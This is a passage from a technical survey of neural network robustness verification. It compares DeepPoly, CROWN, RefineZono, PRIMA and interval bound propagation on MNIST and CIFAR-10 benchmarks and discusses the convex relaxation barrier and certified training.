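DeepPoly computes the numeric bounds by substituting constraints back to the input, much as CROWN does. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a neuron adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Each ReLU outputs at most 2, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4. Substituting the upper constraints gives

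½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2,

which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2. To save time, DeepPoly can also stop the substitution at an earlier layer and use the numeric bounds stored there.

### DeepPoly against AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ

Singh and colleagues used the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out any that the network misclassified. They compared the four tools on an MNIST network with 610 hidden units, using one processor thread and values of ε from 0.005 to 0.03. DeepPoly was the fastest and verified the most images. DeepZ and Fast-Lin verified equal shares, and AI2 was much slower and less precise than the other three.

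The other tests compared parallel versions of DeepPoly and DeepZ. These are results for the fully connected networks:

| Network | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ verified | DeepPoly verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, ReLU | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
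| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

DeepPoly was also faster on all of these networks, by up to seven times on the smallest CIFAR-10 one. Part of its advantage builds up from layer to layer, because tighter bounds in early layers leave fewer unstable ReLUs in later ones. Singh and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs on two of the networks, and DeepPoly had fewer than DeepZ on both.

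The picture was different for large convolutional networks trained with DiffAI. Times are averages per image.

| Network | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97%, 5 s | 97%, 50 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37%, 17 s | 43%, 88 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97%, 133 s | 97%, 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50%, 39 s | 52%, 322 s |
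| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33%, 46 s | 40%, 331 s |

On convolutional networks, DeepPoly took 3 to 10 times as long as zonotope analysis and verified at most a few percent more images. Singh and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the sparse connections in convolutional layers, which zonotope analysis exploits better.

"An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks" also states that DeepPoly is always more precise than the other tools on its benchmarks, but DeepZ was more precise on the 34,688-unit network at ε = 0.2 and slightly more precise on smaller DiffAI networks at some values of ε. As the comparison of slopes in the previous section showed, a smaller area at each neuron does not guarantee a tighter bound on the output. DiffAI's use of zonotopes in training may also have favored DeepZ.

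### Proofs that survive rounding

DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding errors, unlike Fast-Lin. DeepPoly represents each coefficient as a small interval that contains the exact value. It also rounds bounds outwards, as ReluVal does.

This complicates back-substitution, because the choice between a neuron's lower and upper constraints depends on the sign of its coefficient. If the coefficient's interval includes both negative and positive values, neither choice is safe, so DeepPoly uses the neuron's numeric bounds instead. This loses some precision but keeps the result valid. For sigmoid and tanh, rounding can also tilt a line so that it cuts through the curve. Singh and colleagues found that this happens often when the perturbation is small, so DeepPoly checks for it and switches to a box when necessary.

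### A rotated digit

DeepPoly's input region is a box, with a range for each pixel. A box does not describe a set of rotated images well, because each pixel of a rotated image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original, and all the weights change together as the angle changes.

Singh and colleagues proved that the MNIST network with 610 hidden units recognizes one image of a 3 after any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees, even if every pixel first changes by up to 0.001. They applied interval arithmetic to the rotation program to find a range for each pixel, then gave the resulting box to DeepPoly. A single box for all angles contains too many images that are not rotations of the original, so they divided the angles into 220 ranges of half a degree each. To get tighter boxes, they divided each range into 300 smaller ones, computed a box for each, and enclosed the 300 boxes in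 one.

| Boxes for DeepPoly | Angle ranges per box | Total time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 s | not proved |
| 1 | 10,000 | 24 s | not proved |
| 220 | 1 | 5 min 52 s | not proved |
| 220 | 300 | 7 min 59 s | proved |

According to Singh and colleagues, this was the first proof of robustness to rotations with this kind of interpolation. It covers one image and a small network, but it shows that a fast incomplete verifier can be used as part of a larger verification method. Splitting the region is practical here because the angle is a single number.

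### How close is DeepPoly to CROWN?

For an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly and CROWN use the same upper line, and both use the lower line that encloses the smallest area with it. They differ only when u = −l, where the flat line and the line with slope 1 enclose the same area. In that case, DeepPoly uses the flat line and CROWN uses the line with slope 1.

All the unstable neurons in the two-neuron network are ties of this kind, so for y = a − b, DeepPoly gets the exact bound of −4 and CROWN gets −8. For y = a − c, where c is the neuron added in the previous section, the results are reversed. Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, and the Zurich group itself later described the two methods as equally precise.

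The CROWN and DeepPoly papers appeared within a few months of each other and don't mention each other, but each group knew some of the other's earlier work. Zhang and colleagues cite AI2, and Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with Fast-Lin, which CROWN extends. Both groups had seen the limits of parallel lines, and the smallest area is a natural criterion for choosing a replacement.

Some differences remained:

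- **Smooth activation functions.** CROWN searches for a line that touches the curve, while DeepPoly takes the slope at the flatter end of the input range. For tanh between −2 and 2, CROWN's upper line passes through 0.20 at x = 0 and DeepPoly's through 0.82, although tanh is 0 there. At x = 2, DeepPoly's line meets the curve at 0.96, while CROWN's reaches 1.36.
- **Input regions.** CROWN accepts balls in any ℓp norm, including Euclidean distance. DeepPoly uses a separate range for each input.
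- **Networks.** DeepPoly supported convolutional layers and max-pooling from the start, while the CROWN experiments did not cover them.
- **Arithmetic.** DeepPoly's bounds allow for rounding errors, whereas CROWN's program used ordinary numerical routines.

Zhang and colleagues searched for the largest ε they could certify for each image, while Singh and colleagues counted how many images they could verify at a fixed ε. Their published results are therefore hard to compare directly, even though the underlying bounds for ReLU networks are almost identical.

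### RefineZono: exact bounds where they matter

Even with better lines, errors accumulate with depth. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) combined DeepZ with the optimizers that exact verifiers use. Its tool, RefineZono, runs DeepZ layer by layer and tightens the bounds of selected neurons before applying the next ReLU rule. In fully connected networks, it uses mixed-integer programs for layers 2 to 4, where these programs are still small, and linear programs based on Planet's triangle for deeper layers.

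One of their examples has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and a neuron that computes

x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.

DeepZ gives a lower bound of 0.5, while the mixed-integer program finds the true minimum, 1. This correction and similar ones in later layers raise the lower bound on the correct output from 1.65 to 3.25 and reduce the upper bound on the other output from 3.6 to 3. RefineZono can therefore prove a property that DeepZ cannot.

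Solving a program for every neuron would take too long, so RefineZono prioritizes neurons with wide bounds and large outgoing weights. It also limits the time for each program, typically to one second on MNIST. If the solver runs out of time, it returns a valid bound, though not the tightest one.

RefineZono verified more images than DeepPoly on six of ten networks and the same number on the other four. On an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons at ε = 0.02, DeepZ verified 31% of images, DeepPoly 47% and RefineZono 67%. But RefineZono took an average of 194 seconds per image, and DeepPoly took 0.2. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same depth and width, RefineZono verified the same number of images as DeepPoly but took 765 seconds per image instead of 0.6.

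RefineZono can also work as a complete verifier by using DeepZ's bounds in a mixed-integer program for the whole network. On an MNIST network with three layers of 50 neurons, this took an average of 28 seconds per image, compared with 123 seconds using bounds from interval arithmetic and 35 seconds using bounds from linear programs. On ACAS Xu property 9, RefineZono split the input region into 6,300 parts and finished in 227 seconds, about four times as fast as Neurify.

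### Relaxing several neurons together

RefineZono tightens the bounds of individual neurons but, like DeepPoly and CROWN, still encloses each ReLU separately. Tight bounds on each neuron cannot recover every dependence between them. In the two-neuron network, a − b always equals s, the sum of the inputs, but when s is 0, the separate triangles allow a = 0 and b = 2. If the output is a − b − c, with c = s + 4 as before, its true value is always −4, but the triangles allow anything from −6 to −2. A *multi-neuron relaxation* encloses the possible combinations of a, b and s in one shape. The smallest such convex shape preserves the equation a − b = s and so gives exactly −4.

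The Zurich group introduced such relaxations in 2019 and developed them further in the PRIMA framework. The *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks* (ERAN), from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, combines these relaxations with DeepPoly and with mixed-integer and linear programs. ERAN also includes DeepZ, RefineZono and GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, and can run as either a complete or an incomplete verifier. Its guarantee against rounding errors does not cover the external solver it uses for the mixed-integer and linear programs.

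The table compares PRIMA with the earlier methods on MNIST networks without robust training. The fully connected networks have 200 neurons per layer. Each entry gives the share of correctly classified images that the method verified and the average time per image.

| Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 0.015 | 13%, 1.8 s | 32%, 0.5 s | 39%, 567 s | 71%, 224 s |
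| 9 layers | 0.015 | 12%, 3.7 s | 30%, 0.9 s | 38%, 826 s | 66%, 395 s |
| Convolutional, 3,604 units | 0.12 | 7%, 1.4 s | 13%, 6.0 s | 21%, 748 s | 61%, 42 s |

PRIMA's figures come from the first 1,000 test images and the others from the first 100, so the comparison is approximate. The hardware may also differ, since PRIMA used a graphics processor for the convolutional network. PRIMA also refined single neurons in the fully connected networks and encoded part of the convolutional network as a mixed-integer program, so the joint relaxations do not account for all of the improvement.

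Abstract interpretation has also remained competitive outside Zurich. PyRAT, which is based on it, is one of the tools that now solve every ACAS Xu query. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) reports that the tool placed second in the 2024 verification competition.

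## Why did test problems shift to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images?

Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex in 2017 and tested it on aircraft networks with five inputs. Two years later, Singh and colleagues introduced DeepPoly and tested it only on networks that classify images. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 inputs, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 because each pixel has three colour values. The table shows the test problems for the main verifiers of the period.

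| Verifier | Year | Venue (field) | Test data | Largest network, in neurons | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 2017 | CAV (verification) | ACAS Xu | 300 | aircraft requirements, some robustness |
| Planet | 2017 | ATVA (verification) | vehicle collisions, MNIST | 1,341, including pixels | robustness, limits on scores |
| AI2 | 2018 | IEEE S&P (security) | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 1,800 (fully connected) | robustness to brightening |
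| Fast-Lin | 2018 | ICML (machine learning) | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | over 10,000 | minimum distortion |
| ReluVal | 2018 | USENIX Security (security) | ACAS Xu, MNIST | 1,024 (MNIST) | aircraft requirements, robustness |
| BaBSB | 2018 | NeurIPS (machine learning) | ACAS Xu, vehicle collisions, others | 300 (ACAS Xu) | aircraft requirements, robustness |
| Neurify | 2018 | NeurIPS (machine learning) | ACAS Xu, MNIST, driving images | over 10,000 | aircraft requirements, robustness |
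| DeepZ | 2018 | NeurIPS (machine learning) | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 88,500 | robustness |
| CROWN | 2018 | NeurIPS (machine learning) | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | over 10,000 | minimum distortion |
| DeepPoly | 2019 | POPL (programming languages) | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 88,500 | robustness, rotation |
| MIPVerify | 2019 | ICLR (machine learning) | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 107,496 | robustness, minimum distortion |
| Marabou | 2019 | CAV (verification) | ACAS Xu, others | 300 (ACAS Xu) | aircraft requirements |
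| BaBSR | 2020 | JMLR (machine learning) | MNIST | 4,804 | robustness |

The shift was gradual and incomplete. Ehlers already used MNIST in 2017, Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal and Neurify on both aircraft and image networks, and the 2019 Marabou paper still relied on the aircraft networks.

### Queries without a domain expert

By 2017, research on adversarial examples had given verifiers a precise question: how much must an image change, by some measure of distance, before a network misclassifies it? Each query needs only a labelled image and a distance ε, so the MNIST test set's 10,000 images give 10,000 queries for each ε. Writing the aircraft requirements, by contrast, required knowing when a turn is safe. Even Katz and colleagues used the simpler kind of query when they checked an aircraft network for robustness at five arbitrary inputs.

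Researchers also wanted proofs because defenses against adversarial examples kept failing. *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) describes a cycle in which a new training technique seems to make networks robust until someone devises a stronger attack. Carlini had helped break many defenses, including ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. When one attack fails, another may still succeed, but a proof covers every attack within the chosen distance.

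Shared networks made verifiers easier to compare. The MIPVerify paper tested networks that other groups had trained, and Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN on the networks from the Fast-Lin tests. Sharing alone can't explain the shift, because the aircraft networks were public too. But there was only one set of aircraft networks, while each new defense gave researchers new image networks to verify.

Machine-learning conferences probably reinforced the choice, although the evidence is indirect. In a 2018 revision of their paper, Carlini and colleagues noted that everyone who presented a defense at that year's ICLR argued that it was robust within some ℓp distance. Anyone presenting a verifier to the same audience had good reason to use the same measure. However, AI2 and DeepPoly appeared at conferences on security and programming languages and used the same images, so machine-learning reviewers'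 expectations explain at most part of the choice.

### Using Reluplex to judge attacks and defenses

Three of Reluplex's developers worked with Carlini on an early attempt to apply exact verification to this debate. For a given image, they searched for the provably closest adversarial example, which they called a ground truth. Researchers can then judge an attack by how close it comes to this minimum distance from the image, and a defense by how much it increases that distance.

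One MNIST network was kept small because verifiers at the time could handle only a few hundred neurons. It had three hidden layers of 24 ReLUs and about 20,000 weights, and classified 97% of digits correctly. A second network had the same layout but was adversarially trained.

Reluplex answers only yes-or-no queries, so finding the distance to the nearest adversarial example required a binary search. The search started with an adversarial example from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label. Reluplex then checked whether the network could give the same wrong label within half that example's distance from the original image. Each answer halved the remaining range, and the search stopped when the range was no wider than 0.001. Starting from an ℓ∞ distance of 0.06, this takes six queries.

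They also measured ℓ1 distance, the total change over all pixels. Reluplex did not support absolute values directly, so they wrote each |x| as ReLU(2x) − x. This added 784 ReLUs, one for each pixel, to a network that had 72.

Each combination of network and distance had 90 searches, one for every wrong label (nine per image) on ten images. The averages in the table cover only the searches that finished.

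| Network | Distance | Searches finished | Attack's average distance | Closest example's average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Ordinary training | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| Adversarial training | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarial training | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

The attack came within about 12% of the closest ℓ∞ example on average, but in many cases the closest example needed 30% or 40% less distortion than the one the attack found. Carlini and colleagues traced these gaps to gradient descent, which had started in the wrong direction and stopped at a local minimum. When they first moved the image slightly towards the closest example, the attack found that example much more often.

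To judge adversarial training, they compared the 35 ℓ∞ searches that finished on both networks. The average distance to the closest adversarial example rose by a factor of 4.2, from 0.039 to 0.165. (They call this a 423% increase, but it is 323%.) In seven of the 35 cases, the distance shrank after adversarial training, by an average of 12.8%. The attack overestimated the minimum distance by about the same percentage on both networks, so they found no sign that the training protected only against the attack it had used.

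These were exact measurements of a defense that was not designed to be provable, but they came from only ten images and one very small network layout. The finished searches were also unrepresentative. On the ordinary network, the attack's average ℓ∞ distance was 0.042 in the finished searches and 0.063 in all 90, so Reluplex tended to finish when there was an adversarial example nearby.

Reluplex finished more often on the adversarially trained network, even though its adversarial examples were farther from the original images. Carlini and colleagues suspected that fewer of that network's ReLUs changed state between the original image and the adversarial example, but they found no significant difference. Their count compared only those two inputs, and a ReLU can have the same state at both but still be unstable over the region between them. MIPVerify's later results suggest that the number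 of unstable ReLUs would have been a better measure.

Carlini and colleagues do not give running times, but Tjeng and Tedrake (2017) report in *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that Katz put the median at two to three days. They tested an early version of MIPVerify on a network of the same size and accuracy. It finished all 90 ℓ1 searches, with a median time of 19 minutes and a maximum of about 11 hours. Even in the ten slowest searches, it took less than five minutes to find an adversarial example within 10% of the smallest distance. Most of the remaining time went into closing that gap and proving that no closer example existed.

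### How images changed the ranking of methods

ReluVal and BaBSB had outperformed Reluplex on ACAS Xu by dividing the input region, but this works poorly with hundreds of inputs. If a first-layer neuron gives every input the same weight and all inputs have equally wide ranges, halving one input's range narrows the neuron's interval by 10% when there are five inputs. The interval narrows by only 0.06% with 784 inputs and 0.02% with 3,072. Halving every range would produce far too many regions to check.

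Splitting a ReLU removes the error from that neuron's relaxation, no matter how many inputs the network has. This gave solvers that split ReLUs, such as Neurify and BaBSR, an advantage on images.

Linear bound propagation scales well to many inputs because additional inputs enlarge only the first weight matrix. In a network with 1,024 neurons per layer, going from MNIST's 784 inputs to CIFAR-10's 3,072 increases that matrix from 0.8 million to 3.1 million weights. Each matrix between hidden layers still has about a million.

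As a network grows, the time needed for an exact search can rise far more steeply than the time needed to compute bounds. On MNIST networks with two layers of 20 neurons, Weng and colleagues found that Reluplex averaged 38 to 360 seconds per image, depending on how they chose the wrong label. Adding a third layer raised this to between 4.7 and 12.6 hours, while Fast-Lin's time rose only from about 3 to about 6 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

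The small values of ε in image tests also helped, because they leave most neurons stable. In five of the six networks in the MIPVerify comparison, only 0.6% to 14% of the ReLUs were unstable on average. But a small ε was not always enough, since 60% of the ReLUs were unstable in the sixth network. All six had received some form of robust training, and without it, even ε = 0.1 had been too large for Wong and Kolter's bound on MNIST.

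### Is closeness in pixels too narrow?

A robustness proof covers much less than an aircraft requirement such as Property 3 of ACAS Xu. Property 3 applies to a whole range of encounters with an approaching aircraft, while a robustness proof applies only to near-copies of one image whose label is already known. The proof does not show that the network will classify a new image correctly, since even a network that gave every image the same label would be perfectly robust.

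Images can also vary in ways other than changes to individual pixels. Tjeng and Tedrake acknowledge that many people dismiss adversarial examples because such changes are unlikely to occur naturally, so they also considered the kind of blurring that camera shake causes. Each pixel became a weighted average of the 5 × 5 pixels around it. The solver could choose the weights but had to use the same ones across the whole image.

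On the three-layer network, the smallest blur that produced a given wrong label had a median ℓ1 distance of 68. When pixels could change independently, the median was 7.5 and the maximum 16.4. An ℓ1 ball large enough to include a typical misclassified blur would also include an ordinary adversarial example for every image and label in the test. A verifier could not prove robustness over such a ball, so it would have to model blurring separately.

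Searching over blurs was easier than searching over independent changes to each pixel. The median time per search fell from 1,116 to 4.9 seconds, because a blur has only 24 free parameters and puts tighter limits on each pixel. For 2,400 of 4,500 combinations of image and wrong label, Tjeng and Tedrake proved that no blur could make the network assign that label. A small fraction of the images kept their correct label under every possible blur, although the network had not been specially trained to resist blurring.

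The main argument for using pixel distance is that it provides a common scale. For any network and image, the minimum adversarial distortion is a single number. Attacks give upper bounds on it, and incomplete verifiers give lower bounds. Researchers can compare verifiers by how tight their bounds are, and defenses by how much they increase the minimum distortion, without agreeing on what the network should do in general. The aircraft requirements have no such scale, because each one either holds or fails.

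Comparisons on this scale still depend on which wrong label is considered. For the two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues give an average exact ℓ∞ distance of 0.041 when the wrong label is the one with the second-highest score. The average is 0.117 for the least likely label, which can make the same network look almost three times as robust.

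## Why did researchers accept verifiers that can answer unknown?

Unlike Reluplex and Planet, DeepPoly and CROWN are incomplete, so they answer "unknown" when their bounds are too weak. Researchers accepted this for several reasons, which varied in strength.

### What an unanswered query costs

A proof from a sound incomplete verifier is as valid as one from a complete verifier. The only drawback is that the incomplete verifier may fail to prove some true properties, and how much this matters depends on the task. An aircraft requirement is a single claim, so an answer of "unknown" gives an engineer no proof to show a regulator. For an image classifier, the usual goal is to estimate the share of test images on which the network is robust. If a verifier proves robustness on 80 of 100 images, the share is at least 80%, and if an attack succeeds on 10 of the others, the share is at most 90%.

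Tjeng and colleagues acknowledge that complete verifiers with a time limit also "behave like incomplete verifiers". Salman and colleagues gave MIPVerify an hour per image on an ordinarily trained MNIST network with only 200 hidden neurons. At ε = 0.05, it left 41% of the test images undecided. It still proved 6% of the images robust, compared with 2% for the best linear programs and 0.6% for Wong and Kolter's quick bound. Raising the time limit can also let a complete verifier settle more queries. Completeness is therefore less useful in practice than in theory, but still useful.

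Hardness results also support accepting verifiers that can answer unknown. Verification is NP-complete, so a complete verifier that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of roughly ln n of the minimum ℓ1 distortion, where n is the number of neurons. For a network with 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9. Under the stronger assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, even some algorithms much slower than polynomial time cannot guarantee such an approximation.

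This theorem also limits incomplete verifiers, because it means no fast method can guarantee tight bounds on every network. It covers only ℓ1 distance, while most verification tests use ℓ∞, and it concerns the worst case. However, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) presents a hardness argument for networks with random noise in their parameters, which suggests that the difficult cases do not depend on finely tuned weights.

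### Training a network to be verifiable

The strongest practical reason was certified training. Training a robust network would ideally minimize its worst-case loss, the highest loss that any allowed change to an image can cause, but computing this exactly takes too long. Adversarial training instead minimizes the loss on examples that an attack finds. This loss is a lower bound on the worst case, so a better attack may find a higher one. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which no attack can exceed.

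The training program needs this bound many times for every image. At MIPVerify's best average of 3.5 seconds per image, a single pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images would take more than two days. The program must also calculate how a small change to each weight would change the bound. Methods that pass bounds through the network are fast and allow this calculation, because they use the same kinds of operations as the network.

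In DiffAI (2018), Mirman, Gehr and Vechev used abstract interpretation for certified training, passing boxes or zonotopes through the network. The first certified training methods had scaled to networks with at most two convolutional layers. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) extended DiffAI to ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used nothing but interval arithmetic. Their method, interval bound propagation (IBP), describes each layer's box by its centre μ and half-width r. A layer with weights W and biases b changes these to

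μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval, μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. At the output, IBP assumes the worst by giving the correct class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. The training loss is

κ · (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores).

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. It then gradually lowers κ to ½ and raises ε to its target. Gowal and colleagues found that ε had to be raised gradually.

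They also merged the last layer with the comparison between classes, so that IBP bounds the difference between two scores directly, as Fast-Lin does.

Interval arithmetic is usually far too loose to verify a network, as the two-neuron example showed. But training a network to minimize the interval bound penalizes weights that make the bound loose. Gowal and colleagues checked this by verifying their trained networks again with a mixed-integer program. The table gives upper bounds on the share of test images that the network can misclassify.

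| Test set | ε | Bound from intervals | Bound from mixed-integer programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

In three of the four rows, the crudest incomplete method came within a percentage point of a solver that was allowed up to ten minutes per image. Tight relaxations therefore mattered less for training than many researchers had assumed.

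### Stable neurons by design

Training can also help complete verifiers. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, combined adversarial training with a penalty on unstable neurons. For a ReLU whose input has bounds l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

If l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If they have opposite signs and are fairly large, the penalty is close to 1. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, so even this method relies on an incomplete verifier during training, although MIPVerify does the final check.

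MIPVerify proved an adversarially trained MNIST network robust at ε = 0.1 on only 19 of 100 images, with an hour for each. Penalizing large weights and removing tiny ones raised the share to 89%, with a limit of two minutes per image. Removing rarely used ReLUs then raised it to 91.6%, and adding the stability penalty raised it to 94.3%. The stability penalty also cut the average solving time from 6.4 to 0.5 seconds, while test accuracy fell from 98.94% to 98.68%. Across three values of ε on MNIST, it made verification 4 to 13 times as fast.

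The next table compares the share of images that verifiers proved robust after different kinds of training. The figures for DiffAI and an extended version of Wong and Kolter's dual method are the ones Xiao and colleagues list.

| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual bounds | 96.3% | 56.9% | 53.9% | 21.8% |
| DiffAI | 96.6% | 82.0% | 52.2% | 35.2% |
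| ReLU stability | 94.3% | 80.7% | 45.9% | 20.3% |
| IBP | 97.8% | 92.0% | 50.0% | 32.0% |

DiffAI's results cover only 500 images and use slightly smaller values of ε on CIFAR-10, so its lead over IBP in the last column may not be real. IBP's clearest advantage is on MNIST at ε = 0.3. A complete verifier was not enough there. On a larger network trained for ReLU stability, the PGD attack failed on 93% of the images, but MIPVerify could prove only 60% of them robust within its time limit.

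IBP also trained quickly. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training images took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with adversarial training and two minutes with dual bounds. Boopathy and colleagues report that CROWN-IBP, which adds CROWN's bounds to IBP, certified up to 9% more on CIFAR-10 but took nine times as long to train. Their own method, SingleProp, needs one extra pass through the network instead of IBP's two, but certifies slightly fewer images.

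Certified training greatly reduces accuracy. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They could prove it correct on 6% of the images at ε = 1/255, the first such result for ImageNet. But it misclassified 84% of the unaltered images, compared with 49% for an ordinarily trained network. Boopathy and colleagues also point out that networks trained with "certified" defenses still need a verifier to certify each new image.

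### How weak are the bounds on other networks?

Incomplete verifiers did much worse on networks without certified training, which are the majority. Even a network trained for one verifier can be hard for another to verify. Xiao and colleagues reported that Raghunathan's semidefinite verifier was much less effective on networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method, and that Wong and Kolter's verifier was much less effective on networks trained with Raghunathan's.

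Fast verifiers could give weak bounds because they take shortcuts, such as fixing the slope of each lower line in advance, or because they replace each ReLU with a relaxation. Better algorithms could remove the error caused by the shortcuts but not the error caused by the relaxation. Salman and colleagues set out to measure how much error would remain without any shortcuts.

Salman and colleagues began by proving that no method that encloses each activation function separately can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the triangle relaxation for every unstable ReLU and the best possible input bounds for every neuron. This limit, which they call the *convex relaxation barrier*, applies to Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and the dual methods.

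The experiments that reached the barrier took more than 22 years of processor time in total, on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. Each image required solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, to find its lower and upper bounds, and then one more for each wrong label.

The table shows bounds on the adversarial error of MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack gives a lower bound, and the last two columns give upper bounds. MIPVerify gives a range when it ran out of time on some images.

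| Training | ε | PGD attack | MIPVerify | Best linear programs | Wong and Kolter's quick bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| certified | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| certified | 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

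Salman and colleagues conclude that solving the relaxation exactly helps too little to matter. This slightly understates the improvement, since in the first row the linear programs closed 35% to 40% of the gap between the quick bound and the true error. But their bound was still about twice the true error, and it took far more computation than most users had available.

They also estimated the minimum adversarial distortion for ten images from each test set. On MNIST networks without certified training, PGD found adversarial examples at 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the linear programs could certify. Some of this gap may exist because PGD does not always find the closest adversarial example. Untrained networks with random weights gave similar results, so the looseness is not just a side effect of training.

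The experiments strengthen the case against relying on incomplete verifiers for ordinary networks, since they suggest that faster or cleverer versions of the same idea would not be enough. They do not undermine certified training, and Salman and colleagues themselves note that IBP had produced some of the best certified networks even though its bounds are looser than those of any of these methods.

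### Ways around the barrier

The barrier applies only to relaxations that treat each ReLU's input as a single number. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it by using the separate values that make up this input, much as Anderson and colleagues' encoding does. Its fast verifier proved more on the paper's test networks than any method subject to the barrier could. Semidefinite programs and multi-neuron relaxations also avoid the barrier.

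Later theory has clarified what these alternatives can achieve. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which functions a network can compute so that a given relaxation is exact. This matters for certified training, which can only succeed if such a network exists. For piecewise linear functions of one variable, DeepPoly's relaxation and the triangle can be exact for every convex function, but interval arithmetic cannot. The triangle is exact for exponentially more networks than DeepPoly's relaxation, and multi-neuron relaxations can be exact for every such function, convex or not, with a single layer.

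*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations remain incomplete no matter how much computation they use. They can become complete if the verifier also rewrites the network into an equivalent one or divides the problem into convex parts.

Tighter relaxations can still be very accurate in practice. *(DNN)²* (2026) added constraints to tighten a semidefinite relaxation and matched the exact mixed-integer answer in 95% of its tests. The paper still describes the barrier as a limit on linear programming methods.

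### Incomplete bounds inside complete verifiers

Salman and colleagues suggested combining relaxations with branch and bound, among other ways to get past the barrier. Extra splits can then make up for loose bounds. ReluVal and Neurify had already worked this way, but BaBSR still solved a linear program for each subproblem.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced almost all of these linear programs with linear bound propagation. This lets a graphics processor bound hundreds of subproblems at once, whereas linear programs are hard to run in parallel on such hardware.

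Their program also adjusts the slope α of each lower line instead of fixing it in advance. It starts from a quick guess and improves the slopes step by step, following the gradient of the bound. A typical linear program finds the best slopes but takes the input bounds of hidden neurons as given. Xu and colleagues' method can produce a tighter result because it improves those bounds at the same time as the slopes.

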